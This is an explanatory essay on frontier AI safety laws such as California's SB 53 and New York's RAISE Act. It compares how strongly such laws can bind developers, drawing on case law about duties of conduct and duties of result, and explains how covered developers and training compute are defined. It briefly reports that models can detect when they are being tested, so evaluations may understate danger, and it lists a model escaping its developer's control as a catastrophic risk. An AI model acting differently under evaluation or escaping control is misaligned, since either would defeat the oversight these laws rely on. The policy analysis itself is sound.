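# Laws that require AI safety monitoring and reporting without guaranteeing safety

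## What it means to require effort rather than a safe result

Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to assess what could go badly wrong, publish how they deal with those risks, and tell the authorities when something does go wrong. The EU's AI Act came first, followed by California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, then New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Laws of this kind can also require officials to monitor, report or take advice. They do not guarantee that AI will be safe, and a developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model that does terrible damage.

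Lawyers distinguish between duties of conduct and duties of result. A duty of conduct, also called an obligation of means, requires someone to make a defined effort or follow a defined process, whatever the outcome. Someone who owes a duty of result breaks it whenever the stated outcome fails to come about. For example, a doctor owes her patient a duty of conduct. She must treat him with the skill of her profession, and if she does, she has met her duty even if he dies. A carrier who accepts a parcel owes a duty of result, and breaks it if the parcel never arrives, even if the driver was careful.

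The difference matters most when someone has to prove a breach. The customer only has to show that no parcel came, while the patient's family needs records to show that what the doctor did fell short of what she should have done. Laws built on duties of conduct require so many plans, assessments and retained copies because without them nobody could tell a breach from bad luck.

### The parts of such a law

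The three state laws share terms that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defined first. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model. Heavier duties apply to a large frontier developer, defined as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

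These developers must watch for catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The EU's AI Act uses a different term, systemic risk, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

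Legislators can assemble such a law from a fairly small kit, and SB 53 has most of it.

| Part | What it is | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk; the state laws call it a "frontier AI framework" | Large frontier developers must write one, publish it and comply with it |
| Risk assessment | The developer's own study of whether a model could cause a catastrophe | Large frontier developers describe their method in the framework and publish summaries of the results |
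| Transparency report | The document a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; the large ones include the risk summaries |
| Incident report | Notice to the state of a critical safety incident, an event on the law's list of things a developer must report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
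| Government report | An account that officials owe the legislature or the public | Yearly and anonymised, from 1 January 2027 |
| Advisory council | Outside experts who advise officials on risk | None; the Department of Technology gives yearly advice on the definitions |
| Audit | An outsider's check on the developer | None |
| Penalty | The price of a breach | Up to $1 million per violation; only the Attorney General can sue for it |

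Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. An independent verification organization is a private body, licensed or recognised by government, that assesses developers or their models. A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it has met stated requirements. Preemption is when federal law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. For example, SB 53 prevents Californian cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk at frontier developers.

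### Where SB 53 stops

The California Legislature nearly said outright that it had chosen a duty of conduct. In finding (p), the last of SB 53's findings, it declared an intent to create more transparency and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Findings explain a statute but are not binding, and no operative section of SB 53 requires frontier developers to take due care.

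The penalty clause is better evidence, because it lists every way a large frontier developer can incur the fine. The developer can fail to publish or send a required document, make a materially false or misleading statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to comply with its own framework. Causing harm is not on the list, but the act counts harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident, so a developer whose model kills a hundred people must report it within 15 days at the latest. If the developer files on time, and had followed its framework and told the truth, it has not broken SB 53. A developer can also break the law without harming anyone, for example by releasing a model without a transparency report.

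None of this gives the developer immunity, because the act does not change duties or remedies under other laws. Victims can still sue under those laws.

### Why legislators settle for effort

The simplest reason to require effort rather than a safe result is that nobody can yet measure whether a model is safe, so it makes little sense to punish people for failing to make one safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described current evaluation techniques as nascent and ad hoc, with no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do. It also cited new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case a good score may understate the danger. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still called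 on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

Developers also hold most of the knowledge about their models. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% about risk mitigations and 15% about the effects of their models in use. An outside agency writing detailed technical rules would have to guess at a lot. But the same gap is a reason not to take developers at their word. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

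Timing is another reason to require effort rather than a safe result. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove useless or unnecessary and late ones may come after the damage. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues placed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues had reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A fixed rule from 2025 might well have aimed at the wrong thing, whereas a duty to keep assessing and reporting adapts as the technology changes and produces evidence for the next law. But if the reports contain nothing legislators can act on, the state will have regulated early without gaining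 that evidence.

### When to regulate management

The theory behind this choice predates the AI debate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divided a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classified regulation by the stage at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage and prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation sets a level of output, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards, write down controls of its own choosing, monitor them and correct them.

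Which type of regulation to use depends mainly on how easily government can measure firms' output and how much firms differ from one another and change over time. Performance standards work when output is easy to measure. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, government can find a good method and prescribe it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds. In meat processing, for example, inspectors who looked at carcasses and smelled them could not detect microbes, and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results are in. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, set a limit at every point where they could control one, and keep records.

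Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, applied the argument to AI. They wrote that a regulator can reasonably expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the standard test for brakes, but that the harmful outputs of a general-purpose model are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They favour management duties and add that good results are "never guaranteed". Their case applies only partly to the frontier laws, because much of it depends on the variety of AI, from hiring software to self-driving cars, while SB 53 covers a small group of companies doing fairly similar work. For that group, the case depends mainly on the speed of change and the measurement problem. If testing matured, performance standards would start to look feasible.

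Coglianese and Lazer also modelled how much pushing a firm needs. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after it has planned; beforehand it has an expectation, E(M). Left alone, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. That gives four cases:

- E(M) > C and M > 0. The firm regulates itself and needs no mandate.
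- E(M) < C but M > 0. Planning looks like a waste of money and turns out to pay, so the law need only compel planning. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act works this way: firms must plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals and need not follow their plans.
- E(M) > C but M < 0. The firm plans willingly, dislikes what it finds, and the law has to compel it to act.
- E(M) < C and M < 0. The law has to compel both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

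A law that makes firms act on their plans, but doesn't make them plan, can discourage planning. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, planning is worth $100,000 to it, and it will plan if doing so costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $2 million measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will enforce, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. A law that holds developers to their own safety frameworks therefore also has to make them write one, and officials have to be able to judge it, because otherwise the cheapest framework is one that commits the developer to very little.

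SB 53 is designed for the fourth case. It penalizes developers for failing to publish a framework or for breaking the one they publish. It is unclear whether the penalties are large enough. In the model, a firm takes a precaution that loses money only if the expected penalty for skipping it is larger than the loss. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, though bad publicity adds to the penalty.

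This approach has two practical difficulties. The first is inspectors' expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 federal audit which found that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the training to evaluate the plants' plans. The second is deciding how much detail to require. Massachusetts asked for a "good faith and reasonable effort", and inspectors may struggle to enforce such wording consistently. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is more specific, naming eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections. A much more detailed rule would deprive firms of the freedom that justified the approach.

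Whether a disclosure law succeeds also depends on its purpose. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal in itself when it is meant to inform the public, and as an elementary form of management-based regulation when it is meant to change the firm's behavior. SB 53 has both purposes, so it works as a transparency law once accurate documents are public, but as a safety law only if developers act differently because of it.

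Legislators do have other instruments:

- A technical standard prescribes the method, and can miss its target; Coglianese and Crum note that a model forbidden to use race as a variable may learn to discriminate from zip codes.
- Licensing forbids training or release until an agency approves, so the agency needs a test it trusts.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm, which spares everyone the task of measuring safety in advance but takes effect only after someone is hurt.
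- A ban removes a use or a product altogether, as Italy's data protection regulator did for a time with ChatGPT.

A state can combine any of these with duties of conduct.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California first considered a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024). It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to keep the ability to shut it down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It would also have required audits, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill still would not have guaranteed safety, because it held developers to a standard of reasonable care.

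Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

That month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the work that became the California Report. The final version, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no bill. It proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", which relies on developers' expertise but requires them to publish what they do and has others check it through third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The report states explicitly that transparency alone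 is insufficient, and cites the tobacco companies as proof.

In July 2025 Wiener wrote many of these recommendations into SB 53, a bill already before the legislature. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0 before those amendments, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the duties that became law. In the Assembly, the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 and the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it 10 to 0. The privacy committee's second analysis, dated 11 September, listed later concessions to opponents, including dropping the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Removing the audits took away much of the bill's means of verification. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

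SB 53 did little to address his complaint about size. It still covers only the largest models and applies its main duties only to companies with the largest revenues. The Legislature conceded in finding (n) that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left that issue to later legislation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred some model releases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, written while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, put the bill's penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and asked whether she would bring it closer to California's law. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had both enacted laws based, like California's, on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting,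 according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and are so far untested. Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

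## Choosing how strong the duty is

The strength of a legal duty depends mostly on its verb. From strongest to weakest, a drafter can require someone to ensure a result, to do what is reasonably practicable, to take all reasonable steps, to take reasonable care, to have due regard to something, to endeavour, or only to publish a description of what they are doing. Courts have had little chance to interpret these words in AI statutes, but they have interpreted them for decades in laws about coal mines, pollution, disability benefits and ski resorts.

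The order is only approximate, because a demanding duty can be hard to enforce. A court can quickly tell whether a company has published a plan, but deciding whether it took all reasonable steps may require a trial with experts on both sides, and the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

### Ensure

Section 1 of the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, headed *The target for 2050*, requires the Secretary of State to "ensure" that net UK emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. On a plain reading, a claimant could prove a breach from the emissions figures alone, however hard the minister had tried. Reid (2012), in *A New Sort of Duty*, defended that reading and called this an "outcome" duty. He noted that Parliament had omitted the usual qualifications about what is reasonable or practicable, and had made ministers responsible for a result that depends on the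 whole economy. Another lawyer, Christopher Forsyth, had told a parliamentary committee that nobody can guarantee hitting a target, so a duty to meet one is at most a duty to use best endeavours.

A British court may not have to choose between them for a long time. Reid thought that judges might treat any case brought before the target date as premature, and that after the date they could do little except declare what the official figures already showed, since a more useful order would mean telling the government how to run the economy. The European Court of Justice has been less hesitant. When Britain missed the EU's standards for bathing water and offered several excuses, the court held that only excuses written into the directive were acceptable.

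The Child Poverty Act 2010 used the same verb for four targets due in 2020, but the duty was never tested because the Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016 removed the income targets four years before they were due. The 2016 Act also renamed the older statute the Life Chances Act 2010. Ministers must now instead report to Parliament each year on children in workless households and on how well pupils in England do at the end of Key Stage 4, at about age 16. A legislature that imposes a duty of result on its own government can repeal that duty before the deadline.

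In international law, "ensure" can mean much less than "guarantee". The law of the sea requires states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies to ensure that those companies obey the rules. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this is an obligation of conduct, which it called due diligence. The state must use adequate means and do its utmost, but it is not in breach merely because a company breaks the rules. The chamber added that due diligence becomes more demanding as the activity becomes riskier and as science advances, so precautions that were once sufficient may become inadequate.

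The International Court of Justice applied due diligence to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion of July 2025, and described the standard as stringent. Whether a state has been diligent depends on, among other things, the available science, international rules and standards, the state's own capabilities and whether it assessed the risks. But the court treated the Paris Agreement's duty to prepare, submit and maintain successive national climate plans as an obligation of result. A state therefore breaches that duty if it submits no plan, whatever its reasons. If it submits a serious plan and fails to meet it, it is in breach only if it was not diligent. The American frontier AI laws similarly impose strict duties about documents and much weaker ones about danger.

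A drafter who writes "ensure" should also state which kind of duty it creates, because otherwise that may depend on which court hears the case.

### Do what is reasonably practicable

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure that the way they run their business does not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 2 protects employees in similar terms.

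The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a mine, summarised by CASCAIDr, a British legal advice body, in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. An owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The court said that deciding this means weighing the risk against the burden of removing it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

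The order of proof makes the duty so strong. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a note on the leading House of Lords ruling, explains that the prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve the safe result, and the employer must then establish the defence. The prosecution does not have to identify what the employer did wrong. SHP Online, a trade magazine for safety managers, quoted Lord Hope as saying that when someone is injured at work "the facts will speak for themselves". The Lords accepted that a prosecutor might need more evidence if nobody had been hurt.

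The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which enforces the act, has published the principles its inspectors use, and several would matter to an AI developer:

- The company's finances are irrelevant. A small firm cannot plead that it could not afford a precaution.
- The greater the risk, the more disproportionate the cost has to be before the company can refuse it. HSE has no formula for this.
- A practice that everyone in the industry follows may still fall short, and new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable.
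- Companies have to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm.

HSE also says its inspectors probably make most of their judgments by comparing a company with established good practice, and rarely need an explicit calculation. That comparison is easy for ladders and scaffolding. A regulator of frontier models would have much less good practice to compare with, so it would have to do the calculation more often.

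The phrase "reasonably practicable" imposes a weaker duty on a government than on an employer. A statute from 2000 required ministers to publish a strategy for ending fuel poverty "as far as reasonably practicable". When Friends of the Earth sued over the strategy's targets, the Court of Appeal held in 2009 that ministers had to try to meet them within the department's existing budget. Reid quotes the court's view that it would be "constitutionally startling" for judges to reorder public spending. Ministers can therefore plead a lack of money, which employers cannot do, so a drafter who copies the phrase from one kind of statute to the other will not get the same duty.

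### Take all reasonable steps, or reasonable care

"All reasonable steps" sounds almost as strict, because the duty-holder has failed if someone can point to one more reasonable step. Courts do apply it that way against companies. Under British equality law, an employer avoids liability for harassment by its staff if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Allay v Gehlen* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling against an employer that had trained its staff, because the training had gone stale and refreshing it would have been a reasonable step.

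The phrase "all reasonable steps" has so far had little effect in court against public bodies. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 binds 48 of them, from the Welsh Ministers to local health boards. Each must publish objectives that serve seven national goals, such as "a resilient Wales", and take all reasonable steps to meet them. *Hope-Bearing Legislation* (Stokes and Smyth, 2024) reports that three High Court judges in two cases took the view that claimants cannot enforce the act through judicial review. One of them, Mrs Justice Lambert, called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

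Stokes and Smyth think this is too sweeping. They argue that the duty to publish objectives is an ordinary one, because a public body either published them or did not. The duty to take "reasonable steps" is weaker, and a court would probably step in only if the body had behaved irrationally, which is notoriously hard to prove. But each body must also publish a statement of how it will meet its objectives, and if it flagrantly acted against that statement, the statement would be a benchmark for what was reasonable. No Welsh case has tested this idea, though SB 53's fine for breaking a published framework works similarly.

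Reasonable care, the standard in SB 1047, comes from ordinary negligence law. The injured person normally has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, that the harm was foreseeable, and that the carelessness caused it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American developers already owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. A statute that repeats it mainly changes who can enforce it and when, for example by letting an attorney general act before anyone is hurt.

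Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never find out AI was involved. Foreseeability is also uncertain when a criminal misuses the model, since some courts have refused to hold gun makers liable for foreseeable misuse of their guns. But developers have published so many warnings about misuse that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

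Courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does, but they can find the whole industry careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court held that the tug's owner had breached its duty, even though most tugs did without a radio, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could similarly find an AI developer careless for skipping an inexpensive test that most other developers also skip.

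### Have due regard

A duty to have due regard to something is a duty to think about it properly before deciding. The best-tested example is Britain's public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A claimant has to show that the decision-maker did not really confront the issue, however bad the decision was.

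The leading case concerned a decision by the minister for disabled people to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live in their own homes. She had taken a personal interest, received at least three briefings and had an equality impact assessment, and the High Court thought that was enough. As CASCAIDr's *Stuart Bracking & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2017) recounts, the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2013 and quashed the decision. A vague awareness that she owed duties to disabled people was not enough. Her officials' papers had mentioned users' worries but had not told her plainly that closure seriously threatened independent living for many people.

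An official who considers the facts can still make a harsh decision. The Upper Tribunal's *LS v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014) concerned a rule that restricted a £500 maternity grant, with few exceptions, to families with no other child under 16. Before making the rule, the department had looked at census figures showing that 58.1% of households with children had two or more, compared with 73.0% of Pakistani and 75.8% of Bangladeshi ones, so the rule was likely to affect those families more. The mother who challenged it lost, and the tribunal explained that a court cannot interfere just because it would have given equality more weight.

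White and Milford (2020) reported that a High Court judge had doubted parts of the *Bracking* guidance. But in August 2020 the Court of Appeal restated the main principles in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors*, which is probably the best precedent for AI. The case concerned live facial recognition software called NeoFace Watch, which South Wales Police had been trying out in public places. Nobody had shown that the software was biased by race or sex, but the police lost because they had never tried to find out whether it was.

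They had three answers, and the court rejected all of them:

- *A person checked every match before anyone acted on it.* The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that a safeguard at the end does not replace the duty to inquire at the start.
- *An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no bias.* He knew nothing about the people who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system deleted their data almost immediately, so his figures could not settle the question.
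- *The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons.* The court found that understandable, but held that the police could not discharge their own duty by relying on somebody else's secrecy.

The court agreed that this duty is "of process and not outcome" and does not require the impossible, but it does require reasonable inquiries about what the decision-maker does not yet know. That is a substantial demand when the decision concerns an AI model, because much of the danger lies in abilities that nobody has looked for.

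### Endeavour

A duty to endeavour requires someone to try. Reid ranks it above a duty to have regard because it requires action as well as thought. In court, however, it has usually been weaker, because claimants can seldom show that nobody tried, while they can use the papers to show that a minister never considered something. Reid quotes a leading administrative law textbook as saying that an authority risks being legally compelled to perform its general duties only in the unlikely event of "total default".

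Japan's first AI statute, the AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025, is based on duties to "endeavour". Businesses that use AI must endeavour to make their operations more efficient and create new industries with it, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. Research institutions have similar duties, and members of the public must endeavour to learn about AI. The government is to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can then give companies guidance and advice, but the Act sets no penalties.

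The act exists mainly to promote AI, and it asks businesses to try to adopt the technology, not to make it safe. The duty to cooperate is worded more firmly and could matter more for safety, for instance if officials investigated an incident and asked a developer for information. But the act provides no remedy even if someone proves that a company refused to cooperate, so the company would face only informal pressure from the government.

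### Describe and publish

Laws at the bottom of the ranking require someone only to describe what they are doing or plan to do. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act has since 1970 required US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of a major project's likely environmental effects before approving it.

In *Robertson v Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental impact statement to discuss ways of limiting damage in reasonable detail, but does not oblige anyone to adopt them. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State that threatened local air quality and a herd of mule deer. Opponents argued that it first needed a complete plan for limiting the damage. The court wrote that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The agency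 could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court made environmental impact statements harder to challenge. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after preparing a statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the statement should have said more about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference over what to study and how deeply. Even a flaw in a statement does not automatically invalidate the approval. A claimant must now show that the agency's choices fell outside a broad zone of reasonableness, and probably also that the flaw could have changed the decision.

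A developer under such a duty breaks the law if its document is missing, incomplete or false, but not if the document accurately describes a weak safety programme. This limited duty is at least easy to enforce. In a 2008 case that Reid discusses, the European Court of Justice held that a resident of a polluted city could compel the authorities to draw up an air quality plan, but could not insist that the plan guarantee clean air.

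### One release under seven verbs

Suppose a developer tests a new model with the same methods as its competitors, finds nothing alarming, publishes accurate documents and releases the model. Five months later, somebody makes a pathogen using an ability that the tests missed, and 60 people die. One more test, costing $1 million, would have found the ability. Before the release, a well-informed expert would have put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 1,000.

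Seven countries have identical laws apart from the verb.

| Verb | What decides the case | Did the developer break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that no model contributes to a catastrophe | The deaths | Yes |
| Do what is reasonably practicable | Whether the developer can prove that the extra test was grossly disproportionate to the risk | Probably |
| Take all reasonable steps | Whether the extra test was a reasonable step | Uncertain |
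| Take reasonable care | Whether the claimant can prove that a careful developer would have run the test | Probably not |
| Have due regard to the risk | Whether the people who approved the release considered what the tests might miss | Not if the records show that they did |
| Endeavour to prevent harm | Whether the developer tried | No |
| Describe and publish | Whether the documents were complete and true | No |

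Some arithmetic shows why the second and fourth rows differ. If a life is valued at $10 million, 60 deaths are a $600 million loss, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of them is an expected harm of $600,000. American courts sometimes judge care by a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which treats skipping a precaution as careless if the precaution costs less than the expected harm. The test cost $1 million, so skipping it was not careless by that measure. But $1 million is less than twice the expected harm, so the developer would struggle to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. If the chance had been 1 in 100, the expected harm would have been $6 million and the developer would have broken both laws. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been $6,000 and the developer would have broken neither.

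In a real case nobody would know the probability. Experts might disagree about it by a factor of a hundred, and that uncertainty would hurt the side with the burden of proof. Under "reasonably practicable" that is the developer, and under "reasonable care" it is usually the victims' families. When a technology is this poorly understood, a legislator may change more outcomes by moving the burden of proof than by choosing a stricter standard. Under either standard, the developer could still avoid liability on grounds of foreseeability if it could show that no reasonable expert would have thought of the ability at all.

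### Are unenforceable duties worth having?

Some lawyers think that the weakest duties should not be in statutes. Legislative Drafters' *increasing scourge of nonsense* (2010), a blog post, argued that such duties damage the rule of law, because people respect legislation when it imposes real duties with real sanctions. It criticised, among others, a law that placed a vague duty on the Treasury and made clear only that ignoring it would have no consequences. The description fits the Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010, which set targets for cutting government borrowing and provided that missing them would not make anything unlawful. The next government repealed it. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, has described the Welsh act as merely aspirational, and a member of the Welsh Parliament called it "virtually useless".

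Defenders reply that legislation guides more people than judges. The constitutional lawyer David Feldman included administrators, auditors, ministers, the press and the public (reported in Future Lawyer Blog, 2015). For outcome duties, Reid suggested that once a target is law, officials across government have to take it into account, and the responsible department can cite it when arguing for money. He added that a government that wants to drop the target has to ask Parliament in public. He quoted a minister, Lord Rooker, who said during the climate bill's passage that it was "about trying to change institutional behaviour through a change in the law".

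Reid conceded to critics that weaker duties bring many of the same benefits as an outcome duty, which mostly strengthens them. He also conceded that if a government has several absolute duties, they may conflict, and someone would still have to rank them.

Both sides can find support in what happened after successful lawsuits. In 2012 a court found that ministers had acted unlawfully by preparing their child poverty strategy without consulting the commission Parliament had created to advise them. But UK Human Rights Blog's *Government should have consulted Child Poverty Commission on welfare strategy* (2012) explained that nobody could challenge the substance of the strategy in court. After *Bracking*, the department described in the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Legal Case 4* reconsidered and again decided to close the Independent Living Fund, this time with a franker account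 of the consequences. A second legal challenge failed, and the fund closed in June 2015. The duty had changed what the minister had to know and justify, as its defenders would expect, but it did not save the fund for the people who relied on it.

The defenders' argument is also about governments. Ministers answer to a parliament, compete for budgets and face auditors, so even an unenforceable duty gives somebody a reason to question them. A private AI developer has no parliament to answer to, and if a law tells it only to endeavour, its shareholders and customers may never ask whether it tried. The argument applies better when the company must also publish something that outsiders can check, which is a reason to pair a duty to endeavour with a strict duty to report.

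A soft duty can also be a first step toward a stricter one. In 1985 Japan required employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, and in 1997 its legislature prohibited discrimination against women in both.

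## Choosing which developers and which risks are covered

A law's duties, however strict, cover only the models and dangers that fall within its definitions. Under the three state laws, a company has no duties if its training uses fewer than 10^26 operations, and it has heavier duties if it is above that threshold and its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk then determines which dangers the company has to look for.

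### The two gates

Under the California Legislature's first requirement, a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, the threshold number of computing operations. A start-up that downloads another company's large model and fine-tunes it with little computing is therefore probably not a frontier developer.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Every frontier developer |
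| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Let staff who work on these risks warn the authorities without retaliation | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers |
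| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Give those staff an anonymous channel inside the company | Large frontier developers |

SB 53's fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores its share of these duties does not risk it.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect and added an exemption for academic research on AI at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

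The revenue threshold spares companies that cannot afford a compliance department. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary on this year's proposals for federal AI law, argued that the biggest laboratories can afford lawyers and auditors, but that the cost is a barrier to smaller rivals. However, a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it has any revenue. In California, it would owe only the lighter duties.

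The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would partly fix this by counting spending as well. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the bill keeps the 10^26 test and adds revenue and spending thresholds for the preceding 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Only very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organization.

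A company that has trained a frontier model can be large under the federal bill but not under California's law, or the reverse. One that took in $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large only under the federal bill. One that takes in $600 million a year and spent $500 million on AI over the same three years would be large only in California. Neither law would put its heavier duties on a laboratory with no revenue.

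### Counting operations

Developers rarely publish how many operations a training run took, but there is a usual estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The active parameters are those the model uses for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four to work out how to correct the parameter.

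Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the 10^26 threshold, so the model is not a frontier model. But later training counts too. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained towards the attempts that score well, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. If the developer uses only 3 × 10^24, the total is 9.9 × 10^25 and the model is still not a frontier model, though it might be just as dangerous.

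It is less clear how to count distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 does not expressly add the larger model's computing to the smaller model's total. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the state dropped that rule in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

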